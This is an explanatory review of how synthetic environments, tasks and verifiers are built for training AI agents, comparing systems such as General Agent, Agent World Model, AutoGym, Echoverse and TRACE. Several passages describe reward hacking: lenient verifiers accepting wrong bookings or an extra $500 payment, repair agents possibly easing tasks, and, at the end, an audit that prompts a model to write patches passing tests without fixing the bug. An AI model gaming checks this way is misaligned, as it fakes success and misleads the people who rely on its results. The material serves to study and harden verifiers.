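Unlike ordinary development, SWE-smith's tasks ask the solver to recover the behavior of a correct version of the code that existed before the task was made. This is good practice at finding and repairing faults, but less so at designing something new. Self-play SWE-RL comes closer to design by removing large pieces of code that the solver has to rebuild, though the surrounding program was still designed with those pieces in mind.

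Mined changes include new features, but they too cover only some software work. About 71% of the pull requests that Badertdinov and colleagues collected contained no tests, so their method can't turn these into tasks. Their tasks also have to run in a single container, which excludes many systems that depend on several services or an outside database.

In each of these approaches, developers wrote the tests to protect a program they already understood. They didn't need to anticipate every other way of writing it or test whether a change was worth making. Senior SWE-Bench, which Prime Intellect also hosts, does cover investigation and design, but it has only 50 public tasks, and its grading can use language models with rubrics in addition to tests.

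## General Agent: databases, tools and checks all written by a model

SWE-smith and similar systems start from software that people have written and tested. Businesses such as spas rarely publish their booking software, so Prime Intellect had GLM-5.1 choose the subjects for General Agent and write everything else, including the verifiers. The model's idea of a correct answer is not checked against any outside source.

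### What the two checks establish

For Sarah's spa booking, GLM-5.1 first defined the fields of each record in the database. For example, a service has a category, a duration and a price, and a therapist has a list of specialties. Two more fields hold the target customer and the target service. None of the three tools returns them, so they act as a hidden answer key.

The verifier does not check which therapist was booked. It relies on the booking tool to refuse anyone unsuitable, so a flaw in the tool can make the verifier accept a wrong booking. If GLM-5.1 had left the specialty check out of the tool, the reference solution would still book a massage therapist, and the verifier would still return 0 before the solution ran and 1 after. But a solver could book Sarah with a nail technician and earn full reward.

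The change from 0 to 1 shows only that at least one series of tool calls leads to a state the verifier accepts, not that the customer asked for that state.

A harder task from the same spa may contain a mismatch of this kind. Olivia asks for a facial, a gentle massage and a manicure, with a budget of $200. Prime Intellect's description of the task sets the limit at $195 and adds a rule Olivia doesn't mention, that no therapist or room may be used twice. This could just be an error in the write-up. But if the verifier enforces the $195 limit, it rejects a $198 booking that Olivia would accept, and a reference solution costing $190 would pass without revealing the problem.

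### From one massage to a full spa day

GLM-5.1 starts each subject with an easy task like Sarah's, called tier 0, and then makes it harder in four stages. It has nine ways to do this, including more records to search, conditional rules, tighter budgets, irrelevant tools and misspelled requests. Each family of tasks must use at least five of them. After each stage, a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, attempts the task 20 times. If the model's solve rate is outside the target range, GLM-5.1 revises the task and tries again.

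The table gives the results for the spa. The solve rates come from 50 attempts by each model.

| Tier | Target solve rate | GPT-5-mini | GLM-5.1 | Tools | Steps in reference solution | Database records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80–100% | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 60–80% | 75% | 100% | 7 | 6 | 26 |
| 2 | 40–60% | 55% | 66% | 7 | 8 | 97 |
| 3 | 20–40% | 35% | 10% | 12 | 8 | 122 |
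| 4 | 0–20% | 20% | 22% | 12 | 8 | 184 |

GLM-5.1 does badly on the top two tiers of a task that it wrote. On tier 4, the answer key may be part of the reason. The customer, Mia, is pregnant and wants a massage with soft pressure. In most of its failures, GLM-5.1 books the Prenatal Massage, which the verifier rejects because the database lists it as medium pressure. The answer key's choice is the Couples Massage, which has light pressure.

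Prime Intellect presents this as a test of whether the model reads the data or guesses from a name. That is useful to test, but a pregnant woman coming alone would probably complain if a receptionist booked her a couples massage. A low solve rate on this task partly reflects that the expected answer is debatable, and training on the task would teach the model to give that answer.

### How hard the tasks are, and for whom

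Prime Intellect ran more than 1,000 copies of GLM-5.1 in parallel for several days. They produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains, with 8,159 different tools, 78% of which appear in only one domain. Across all the domains, the tiers compare as follows:

| Tier | GPT-5-mini | GLM-5.1 | Average steps in reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.8% | 96.1% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 75.7% | 92.8% | 8.7 |
| 2 | 60.1% | 89.5% | 13.3 |
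| 3 | 40.7% | 86.3% | 17.2 |
| 4 | 25.1% | 79.2% | 20.5 |

The calibration is imprecise. GPT-5-mini's average on tier 4 is above the 20% limit, so at least some of the tasks are easier than intended. Twenty attempts also give only a rough estimate of a task's solve rate. A task with a true solve rate of 30% has about a 24% chance of scoring 20% or less in one test, and each retry gives it another chance.

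GLM-5.1, which wrote the tasks, has a median solve rate of 98% on the hardest tier, so most groups of eight rollouts would contain no failures and give GRPO no training signal. Prime Intellect concludes that GLM-5.1 has little left to learn from this version of the corpus.

GLM-5.1 only had to write tasks that were hard enough for GPT-5-mini, so this doesn't mean that a model can't write tasks that are hard for itself. Prime Intellect plans to start from the current tier 4 and test difficulty with a stronger model.

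### Tasks too hard for the model that wrote them

The method of starting with an easy task and making it harder comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An agent receives a task category, such as trip planning, and fills a database with information it generates or finds on the internet. It then writes tools, a simple task, a solution and a verifier. Next, it makes the task harder in steps, adding tools if necessary. The solution may use only the tools and ordinary calculation, so it can't read the answer directly from the database.

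In one example, the user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction repeated. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the day's two restaurants must together cost no more than 350 yuan and each have at least four stars. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. A program can check a finished plan against these rules almost instantly, but finding one requires searching a huge number of combinations.

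DeepSeek tested several models on 50 of its generated tasks, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the one used to write them:

| Model | Solved on one attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 82% |

So a generator can write tasks that it usually fails to solve. Faulty tasks could explain some of the failures, but not most, because GPT-5 solved 82% of the tasks within four attempts.

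The generator has some advantages over the solver. It builds the database, it can revise its solution until the verifier accepts it, and it can add one rule at a time to a problem it has already solved. A task can also be hard because it has many easy steps. If a solver gets each of 20 independent steps right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task only 82% of the time. Tasks like these can train a model to search thoroughly and avoid careless mistakes, but they are less likely to teach it a fact or business rule that the generator doesn't know.

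### What the training runs measured

Prime Intellect tried reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The two experiments used different models and measured different things.

Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps on every tier except the easiest. The average reward rose from 30% to about 70%, and the number of turns per attempt rose from roughly 8 to 24. With 32 tasks per step, each task came up only about twice, so the model probably didn't just memorize answers. However, the reward was measured on the training tasks, using verifiers that GLM-5.1 wrote. Prime Intellect reports no outside benchmark for this model, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement transfers to other tasks.

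The fine-tuning experiment did measure transfer. It fine-tuned a pretrained-only version of Nemotron-3-Nano on about 4,400 of GLM-5.1's attempts. The model's score rose from 18.9% to 52.3% on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, and from 0.6% to 12.1% on part of MCP-Atlas, which uses real tool servers. Nvidia's finished version, trained on far more data, scores 73.5% and 45.5%.

A model that starts near zero can gain a lot just by learning how to format a tool call, and any other set of tool-use examples might have helped as much. Prime Intellect also didn't filter out failed attempts, so the experiment didn't use the verifiers. It shows that GLM-5.1's behavior in generated environments is worth imitating, but it doesn't test whether the rewards are good.

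*DeepSeek-V3.2* provides better evidence on reinforcement learning with generated tasks. After supervised training, DeepSeek trained a version of its model with reinforcement learning on these tasks alone. The model improved substantially on τ²-Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, none of which supplied environments or tools for training. A model trained only on search and coding environments didn't improve on these benchmarks, so additional reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the gains. In the full training mix, only 4,417 of about 85,000 agent tasks were generated this way.

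### A thousand applications, most with bugs

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, whose 1,000 environments served as a comparison for Agent-World. GPT-5 first lists ten things a user might want from an application, such as an online shop. It then designs the database, sample data and tools to meet these requirements. If any code crashes, the software sends GPT-5 the error message with a request to fix the code. A typical environment has 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code.

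The generated code can run and still contain bugs. When two language models inspected 100 of the environments, one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Most bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, but overall the bugs made between 11.5% and 14% of tasks impossible.

Wang and colleagues therefore use both code and a language model to determine the reward. A program compares the database before and after the attempt, and the language model makes the final decision based on that comparison and the agent's actions. Training Qwen3-8B with this combination gave a BFCL score of 65.9%, compared with 60.0% with the program alone and 55.5% with the language model alone. The language model's decisions aren't fully consistent, however, and 9.2% of the rewards changed when GPT-5.1 judged the same attempts five times.

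The trained models improved on three benchmarks that hadn't influenced the environments:

| Model | BFCL v3, before → after | τ²-Bench, before → after | MCP-Universe, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9 → 64.5 | 15.8 → 22.6 | 6.2 → 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 → 65.9 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 6.7 → 11.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.3 → 70.2 | 36.7 → 39.0 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

The BFCL gains look less impressive when broken down by task type. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on one set of single-turn tasks rose from 59.6% to 80.4%, but its multi-turn score rose only from 43.9% to 45.0%, which is surprising because the training consisted of multi-turn tasks.

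Much of the gain on BFCL probably came from the models getting used to an unfamiliar test interface. Wang and colleagues made the models reach every tool through two general ones, one that lists the available tools and one that calls a tool. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the same single-turn category with ordinary function calling. It scored 87.8% before Agent World Model training and 87.5% after. Agent-World's comparison also showed little or no improvement on BFCL.

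More environments helped in Wang and colleagues' own tests. Training the smallest model on 10 environments made it much worse, while 100 improved it and 526 improved it further. These results don't show whether adding environments is better than making each one deeper.

### Fixing the answer before the question

In Agent World Model, GPT-5 writes a task before anyone knows whether the environment will support it. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) reverses this order. Its generator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first writes a blueprint with the route to a solution, the data the solution needs, the criteria for success and some misleading data. It then writes the user's question and fills the database.

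In one blueprint, Marcus buys metal parts for a manufacturer. The solution is to find his Asian suppliers' deliveries for the quarter, calculate the share that arrived on time, and compare it with a target in the company's policies. The software runs this calculation on the finished database instead of using a figure from the blueprint. The result is that 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) were on time, below the 90% target.

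One trap is a second target of 85%, which applies to a different measure. An agent that used this target would still conclude that the suppliers were failing, so the verifier also checks which target the agent reports. Another is that the delivery log shows only 50 rows at a time.

Marcus's question is deliberately vague. He asks whether "our APAC vendors" are "hitting the mark this quarter", without mentioning metals. The agent sees only this question and the environment (the delivery log and the policies). If neither indicates that Marcus handles only metals, an agent could reasonably include every Asian supplier, and the verifier would reject its answer. A blueprint guarantees that a route to the answer exists, but the question must still contain enough information for the agent to identify that route.

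Noronha and colleagues compared how difficult tasks from several sources were for Claude Opus 4.6, which is stronger than the generator. All the tasks used the same seven tools. They counted a task as hard if its average score over eight attempts was below 0.3, and easy if it was 0.8 or more.

| Source of tasks | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
| Agent World Model | 4% | 6% | 90% |
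| AutoGym, easier settings | 10% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| AutoGym, harder settings | 39% | 10% | 51% |

The harder settings use vaguer questions, more misleading data and more complicated solutions. They produce more hard tasks than the experts did but fewer medium ones, and medium tasks usually give the strongest training signal.

Difficulty figures like these mean little until faulty tasks are repaired or removed. Before Noronha and colleagues repaired the tasks from the harder settings, about 200 of 350 (57%) looked hard. After three rounds of repairs and removals, about 109 of the remaining 280 (39%) were hard. So at least 90 tasks, nearly half of those that had looked hard, either were hard only because of faults or were removed because nobody could fix them. People then checked every remaining task, so the final set wasn't produced by automation alone.

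The evidence about training is limited. Noronha and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on 600 generated instruction-following tasks. Its reward rose steadily over 500 steps, but they report no benchmark scores for it.

### A ceiling set by the strongest solver

Another way to remove impossible tasks is to keep only those that a strong model can solve. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) did this for command-line tasks in *Endless Terminals*. A language model wrote each task, its container and its tests, and then OpenAI's o3 attempted the task 16 times. The researchers discarded tasks that o3 failed on all 16 attempts, about half of the candidates, which left 3,255.

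A task can fail this filter because it is impossible, because its tests reject correct work, or because it is too hard for o3. The filter can't distinguish these cases, so it throws away the hardest valid tasks along with the broken ones. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the difficulty of their tasks to what o3 can do.

The limit isn't sharp, because it depends on the number of attempts. DeepSeek used a similar filter but required only one success in 100. If the attempts are independent, a valid task's chance of surviving is:

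| Solver's true success rate | At least one success in 16 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 15% | 63% |
| 5% | 56% | 99% |
| 20% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A ceiling set by o3 hardly matters for a small model. Gandhi and colleagues trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all far below it. Even after training, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, solved only 53.3% of new tasks from the same generator and 3.4% of the tasks in TerminalBench 2.0.

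The ceiling matters much more to a company training the strongest model available, since it has no better solver to use as a filter. It keeps only tasks that its own model can already solve occasionally. Training can still raise the success rate from 1% to 90%, and the improved model may then solve tasks that the filter had rejected, so the ceiling can rise over time.

A reference solution avoids this limit, because it shows that a task is possible even if no solver has managed it. General Agent's top tier accepts solve rates down to zero, so a task that GPT-5-mini always fails can be kept. The risk is that the solution and the verifier share a mistake. Success by a separate solver is better evidence that the request makes sense, though it doesn't rule out a lenient verifier. Of the tasks that Gandhi and colleagues kept, o3 solved roughly half on all 16 attempts. Those tasks may be easy,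 but tests that accept almost anything would give the same result.

### Simulating an environment instead of coding it

A language model can also simulate the environment. When the agent calls a tool, the model makes up a plausible reply, so nobody has to write or debug any software.

Tang and colleagues used one small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write the tasks, play the customer, invent the tools' replies and grade the attempts. The only other material was a list of tool descriptions. As the agent improved, the system gave it more tools, vaguer customers and stricter grading.

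Another copy of Qwen3-8B, trained in this simulation, improved from 39.9% to 46.4% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Training with Agent World Model left the score at 39.8%, and EnvScaler, another set of coded environments, raised it to 44.5%. The gains on τ²-Bench were too small to mean much, at one to three extra tasks in each of its three domains. Without the gradual increase in difficulty, the multi-turn score was 41.5%, so most of the lead over Agent World Model came from adapting the tasks to the agent, which coded environments could also do.

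Training in the simulation took 30 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 170 for EnvScaler, and needed no expensive model to write code beforehand. But a simulator has to generate text for every tool call, while coded environments don't. Wang and colleagues found that training was much slower with GPT-5 as a simulator than with their coded environments.

A simulator lacks a reliable record of what has happened. In the coded spa, booking a therapist marks them as busy, and every later call reads the same database. A simulator might confirm Sarah's booking and then, two calls later, list the same therapist as free, so the agent would learn from a world where bookings don't always last.

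In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in frontier models as well. They tested seven models on 400 examples from 167 environments. The models predicted the resulting state much less accurately when an action changed something than when it only looked something up. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated text environments, describes a related problem in which the simulator's replies become less realistic as the agent reaches situations that were not in the simulator's training data. One remedy it lists is to put a real database behind the tools, as Agent World Model does.

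Grading is also less reliable, because there is no database to inspect. Tang and colleagues tested their simulated verifier on 410 attempts, most with known answers. It accepted 93% of the correct attempts, but 28% of the attempts it accepted were wrong.

In the most direct comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same models on the same tasks and tools, with either code or GPT-5 producing the replies. Code gave the higher overall score for all three model sizes on all three benchmarks, by between half a point and 13 points. This is good evidence that consistency helps when the tasks are the same.

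A simulator is most useful where the real environment is slow or can't be reset. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called DreamGym, made by training Llama-3.1-8B on recordings of agents using real environments. Before each reply, it reasons about what the agent's action would do, using the history of the attempt and similar recorded cases. Its replies were less consistent when the history was removed. Removing the reasoning led to more invented facts and cut the agent's success rate in WebShop, an imitation online store, from 63.9% to 55.8%.

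The table shows success rates for a Llama agent of the same size, trained with GRPO. A step is one action and its result.

| Training | Real steps during reinforcement learning | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

Training in DreamGym alone nearly matched training in the real environment on WebShop but fell short on ALFWorld with every model and training method that Chen and colleagues tried. It did better on WebArena, whose websites are slow and hard to reset, and took between a fifth and a third of the training effort, though scores there were still low.

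Simulated practice followed by a little real practice worked best overall. Across WebShop and ALFWorld, it beat training entirely in the real environment in nine of twelve comparisons and was at most 1.2 points behind in the others. It also used far fewer real steps, though the simulator had needed recordings from the real environments.

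## Echoverse: whether the number or the depth of environments matters more

Agent World Model's generator wrote 1,000 applications, and its software mainly repaired code that crashed. For Echoverse, released in July 2026, Microsoft Research built only twelve environments, checked each one much more closely, and kept repairing them based on what happened when models used them.

Ten of the environments imitate whole applications, such as email, online banking and a lodging site called EchoStay. Each of the other two gives practice with a single control, either the date picker or the search filter. An agent uses all of them through a browser, as a person would.

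Microsoft had GPT-5.4 attempt the tasks, then trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate 21,009 of its successful rollouts. The smaller model's average score across fourteen sets of Echoverse tasks rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. It improved much less on two live-website benchmarks not used in its training, rising from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web.

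### Writing the requirements first

People start each environment by writing a few seeds, which describe typical scenarios, tasks and features. Agents expand the seeds into a specification and then into a list of checkable claims. For EchoStay, one claim might be that a guest can set the number of people on a booking and that the saved booking contains that number.

Agents write the database, the server code and the web pages only after that. Other agents test every claim by using the site in a browser and reading its database. When a claim fails, a repair agent fixes the responsible part, and undoes the fix if it breaks something else. The environment moves to the next stage once at least 95% of its claims hold and no serious fault remains.

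The next stage produces tasks about records that exist in the database, such as a particular listing. An agent then checks whether each task is possible by using the site and reading the source code. This lets it distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, which the filter in Endless Terminals couldn't do.

Having separate agents build and test the site gives some protection against shared mistakes. But the claims come from the specification, so the tests can't catch what it omits. If it doesn't say that a host can refuse a booking, no claim will cover that.

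The software grades each task against a reference that an SQL query retrieved from the database when the task was created. For a lookup, a language model compares the agent's answer with the reference and accepts small differences, such as $288 for $287.62. For a change, the software lists every difference between the database before and after the rollout, and the language model decides whether the required change is among them. The model doesn't see the agent's own report of what it did, so an agent can't earn a reward by claiming a booking it never made.

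The grading instructions also say to accept extra changes, which is sensible if an agent stars an email while marking it as read. But an agent that paid the right electricity bill and also sent $500 to a stranger would pass under the same rule, which is a more harmful version of the unwanted facial in the spa example.

### What makes an environment deep

Microsoft calls an environment deep if an agent can complete every workflow its tasks need entirely through the interface, and each workflow has an effect precise enough to check. Depth therefore depends on the tasks. An imitation bank doesn't need mortgages if no task involves one. A lodging site with many pages is still shallow for tasks that require setting the number of guests if the agent can't set it.

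Taken literally, this definition would count a very simple site as deep. If the only task were to save a listing as a favourite, a working button would be enough. Microsoft therefore adds properties that a workflow should have. For example, early choices should restrict later ones, and cancelling a meeting should remove it from everyone's calendar.

The experiment on depth tests these added properties more than the definition. Microsoft built shallow and deep environments for two live websites, the recipe site Allrecipes and the AI model library Hugging Face. The shallow environments had short, self-contained tasks, while in the deep ones, early steps changed what the agent could do later. Microsoft trained one model on each kind and tested both on the live sites.

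| Live site | Before training | After shallow environments | After deep environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

Microsoft concludes that training in shallow environments can be worse than no training. The evidence for this is weak, because the test had only a few dozen tasks per site, and a five-point drop on Allrecipes is about two tasks. The Hugging Face result is more convincing. The 17-point gain is about six more successes in 37 tasks, and the agent ran out of steps on 9 tasks, down from 15. However, each score has a standard error of about eight points.

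The two training sets were also similar in size but not matched rollout for rollout. Deep tasks take more steps, so the deep model may simply have trained on more actions. A fairer test would use more than two sites and train both models on the same number of steps.

### More rollouts or more environments

Microsoft then tested two ways of adding training data. The first was to add successful rollouts from the same twelve environments. Scores in this test are lower than the ones above because many live sites block automated visitors, and the test didn't use the hosted browser service that gets around the blocks.

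| Successful rollouts | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main training | 50.9% | 29.5% |
| 6,400 | 54.8% | 40.1% |
| about 20,000 | 55.6% | 37.2% |

Most of the improvement on live sites came from the first 6,400 rollouts. Tripling that number made almost no difference on WebVoyager and may have hurt on Online-Mind2Web. Scores on Echoverse's own tasks kept rising, so the model was still learning, but what it learned helped mostly inside those twelve environments.

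In the second test, Microsoft increased the number of environments from two to twelve. This time, both the average score on Echoverse's tasks and the WebVoyager score kept climbing. Microsoft doesn't say whether it held the total number of rollouts fixed, so part of the gain could come from extra data. But the first test suggests that, beyond a certain point, extra data alone does little to improve performance on live sites.

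Two other experiments with better controls support the same conclusion. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the numbers of environments and tasks separately, while keeping the number of rollouts and training updates the same. For all three model sizes, performance rose fastest with more environments, more slowly with more tasks, and slowest with more rollouts. With few environments, adding tasks had almost no effect.

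*DeliveryGym* (2026) trained a model to plan a courier's work in simulated cities, with 2,400 rollouts in every run. Going from one city map to eight raised the courier's income by 61%. Going from 200 possible tasks to 144,000 in a single city raised it by 47%. The number of maps doubled three times and the number of tasks about nine and a half times, so each doubling added about 17% for maps and about 4% for tasks. But a new map is probably harder to make than a new task, so the comparison doesn't show which is the better use of money.

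### Why this doesn't justify counting environments

Each environment added in Echoverse was a different application or control, so the number of environments and their variety rose together. Adding ten copies of EchoStay with new colors and listings would also have raised the number to 22, but there is no reason to expect the same benefit.

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has data on larger numbers of environments. Song and colleagues generated 191 environments by having a language model work out what software existing collections of tasks would need, then write each environment as a Python program with about 19 tools. One agent made 100 test calls to each program while another judged the results. Song and colleagues discarded environments where fewer than 85% of the calls behaved properly.

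They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate a larger model's rollouts in different numbers of these environments. Its scores on two tool-use benchmarks rose most steeply between 0 and 20 environments, then more slowly up to the full training set of 140. But fewer environments also meant fewer rollouts, because each smaller set was sampled from the same collection of about 9,000. If the rollouts were evenly spread, the model trained on 20 environments saw about 1,300 of them, a seventh of the full data. The results therefore show diminishing returns from variety and data combined, and the two effects can't be separated.

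Adding environments can also make a model worse. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) gave a multimodal agent 256 training samples from each environment, so that more environments always meant more data:

| Success rate | Best result | With 160 environments |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution tests | 66.3% (40 environments) | 42.1% |
| Out-of-distribution tests | 36.4% (60 environments) | 23.6% |

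A selected set of environments also beat the full collection, which had about 5.7 times as much data. This is direct evidence against treating the number of environments as a measure of training value. The result is still consistent with the case for variety, because what an extra environment adds depends on what it contains and what the others already cover. But the improvement from two to twelve environments may not continue to 160.

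EnvScaler's results also fit Microsoft's argument about depth, although they don't test it. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score by 13 points on BFCL's multi-turn tasks but by only 6.6 points on τ-bench. Song and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to τ-bench's need for careful reasoning about complicated rules, which is harder to learn and to apply in a new setting. Environments with richer rules might improve this reasoning more than additional simple ones would.

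### Learning from failed rollouts

A rollout can fail because the agent made a mistake, but it can also fail because the environment is broken, the task is impossible, or the verifier is checking for the wrong thing. Microsoft sends failed rollouts back to the agents that originally tested the environment. They look for a cause shared by many failures and fix it before using the remaining failures to decide what the model should practise next.

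EchoStay's control for setting the number of guests had this kind of fault. People could use it, but agents often couldn't, so the booking kept the default number. Judging by the score alone, the agent seemed unable to follow instructions. After the control was repaired, 78% of affected bookings could be completed, up from 48%.

In EchoChat, a team messaging application, the fault was in the verifier. The data had changed since its creation, so the verifier no longer matched it. Only 34% of the tasks could be graded before the repair, compared with 99% afterward.

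Repair agents might make tasks easier just to raise the pass rate, so Microsoft counts any repair that makes a task less demanding as a failure. A larger gap is that the process starts from failed rollouts. It is good at finding impossible tasks and false negatives, but it misses false positives because they look like successes. For example, the repair agents would never review the rollout in which the agent paid both the bill and a stranger.

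After two rounds of repairs to EchoStay, a model trained on its tasks scored 38.5%, compared with 16.2% for a model trained before them. Microsoft tested each model on tasks from the version of EchoStay it was trained on, and the repairs changed which tasks existed and how the verifier graded them. The second model may have learned more, or its test may have been fairer or easier.

Another of Microsoft's results suggests that the tests differed. In the main comparison, the model scored 20.5% on EchoStay before the main training, higher than the 16.2% from the model trained on the first version. Either training on the first version made the model worse or the first test was harder, perhaps because some of its tasks were broken. If the main comparison used the repaired version, the rise from 20.5% to 38.5% is a better estimate of the benefit of training on that version, which would be 18 points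 instead of 22.

Microsoft argues that the effects of repairing the environment, the tasks and the verifier can't be separated, since a booking site without a working guest control can't have tasks that need one. That is a fair objection to testing each repair alone, but running the first model on the second version's tasks would still show how much of the rise came from better training data.

### Reinforcement learning in five environments

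Imitating GPT-5.4's successes doesn't teach a small model to recover from its own mistakes. Microsoft therefore continued training with reinforcement learning in five of the environments. It had the model attempt each candidate task four times and kept the 353 tasks that the model solved at least once but not every time.

Each rollout earned a reward based on the database. A browser task can take 50 steps, though, and a single reward at the end says little about which steps helped. A second model, GPT-4.1, therefore looked at the screenshots and gave each step 1 if it had an effect that the next step built on, and 0 if it was wasted. Leaving aside some small penalties, the total reward for a step was:

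| | Useful step | Wasted step |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rollout | 2 | 1 |
| Failed rollout | 1 | 0 |

The model could learn from the useful parts of a failed attempt. To stop it from collecting step rewards without finishing the task, the last step of a failed rollout always got 0 for usefulness.

The success rate on 125 held-out tasks rose from 58.8% to a peak of 69.6% and ended at 68.0%, a net gain of about 11 or 12 tasks. Only the database-based verifier counted in this test, so the model can't have improved its result just by getting higher scores from the judge of individual steps. The held-out tasks came from the same five applications as the training tasks, and Microsoft reports no scores on live websites after this stage. The result therefore shows that the environments work for reinforcement learning, but not that the improvement transfers to other software.

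### Building environments for a diagnosed weakness

Adding or deepening environments does not guarantee that a model will practise what it is bad at. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's failures and builds one environment for each missing skill.

In TRACE, a language model reads successful and failed rollouts from a target benchmark and lists the skills that the tasks require. It then marks each skill in each rollout as present, missing or unnecessary. Suppose checking a refund rule is necessary in 40 of 100 failed rollouts and missing in 24 of those 40, or 60%. Among the successes, it is necessary in 20 and marked as missing in 4, or 20%. The difference is 40 points, and the skill is missing in 24% of all failures. TRACE keeps a skill if the difference is at least 20 points and the skill is missing in at least 10% of all failures, so it keeps this one. It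 drops a skill that is missing equally often in successes and failures, because that skill doesn't explain the failures.

For each remaining skill, a model writes an environment that has the same tools and rules as the benchmark but in which success depends mainly on that skill. Kang and colleagues then train a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, in each environment. When the model is in use, another component chooses which adapter to apply.

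The analysis found four main weaknesses on τ²-Bench, including reasoning about structured data and checking conditions before acting. The scores below are for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

| Training | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on τ²-Bench itself | 37.8% |
| Agent World Model's general environments | 38.4% |
| One targeted environment | 40.3% |
| Four targeted environments, with separate adapters | 48.2% |

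On SWE-bench Verified, three targeted environments raised the same model's score from 26% to 41%. The diagnosis and training there used separate tasks from SWE-smith.

The comparison between one targeted environment and Agent World Model is less impressive than it looks, because the 1.9-point difference is only three of the benchmark's 164 tasks, and the 40.3% is the score of the best of the four adapters. Much of the larger gain also depends on keeping the adapters separate. In an earlier version of the paper, Kang and colleagues trained a single adapter on all four environments together. It scored 40.9%, only one task better than the best single environment, while separate adapters scored 47.0%. The gain came partly from targeting and partly from not having to fit every skill into the same small set of weights.

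Echoverse's two single-control environments are another test of targeting. Microsoft trained models on date pickers, filters or both, then tested them on designs that had not appeared in training:

| Training | New date pickers | New filters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Date pickers | 54.0% | 82.1% |
| Filters | 50.7% | 84.1% |
| Both | 57.3% | 84.8% |

Training on date pickers improved the date picker score by 20 points, but training on filters improved it by 16.7, so targeting the right control added only a few points on new designs. Most of the benefit seems to come from something more general, such as learning to operate unfamiliar controls or noticing when a click has had no effect, although Microsoft presents these gains as targeted.

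### How similar the training should be to the work

Echoverse, EnvScaler and TRACE all support adding an environment when it teaches something the existing ones don't. They differ on how closely a new environment should resemble the work the model will eventually do.

TRACE copies the target's tools and rules, and EnvHarness similarly starts from the agent's weaknesses in a particular environment. Echoverse also provides weak evidence for training in environments that resemble the target. Adding EchoForge, its imitation of a code-hosting site, to an earlier training mix raised the live GitHub score from 58.5% to 63.4%. Those percentages match 24 and 26 successes out of 41 tasks, so the gain may be just two tasks.

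EnvScaler reports contrary evidence. Song and colleagues ranked their environments by how closely their topics and tools resembled those in BFCL, then trained one model on the most similar half and another on the least similar half. Both models improved substantially, with little difference between them. They probably learned general skills, such as gathering information over several tool calls before acting.

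These results are compatible if general habits carry over between environments but local rules don't, as EnvLunch's results suggested. That would also explain why the first 20 environments help so much and later ones help less.

Unlike the other two, TRACE needs successful and failed rollouts from the target, so somebody must already have an environment and a verifier for that work. It can improve an agent on an existing airline benchmark, but it can't reveal that the agent is bad at hospital billing if nobody has built a way to test it. Microsoft built an environment for hospital billing because its researchers judged the work worth automating.

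## An audit of the tests: how often training tasks reward wrong work

Microsoft's repair agents start from failed rollouts, so they don't find verifiers that accept wrong work. Finding those requires checking successful rollouts. Rajan (2026) did this for software repair tasks in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and later versions, the latest from November, corrected several of the original results.

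### Running a patch beside the reference fix

For each task, Rajan asked a model to write up to three patches (changes to the code) that would pass the tests without solving the problem. The model received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which the prompt labelled as the answer to avoid.

A passing patch doesn't show that the tests are faulty, because the model may have written a correct fix despite its instructions. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. When Rajan hid the reference fix from Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) matched that fix except for details such as spacing and comments. When the model could see the fix it was supposed to avoid, only 6 of its 141 passing patches matched it.

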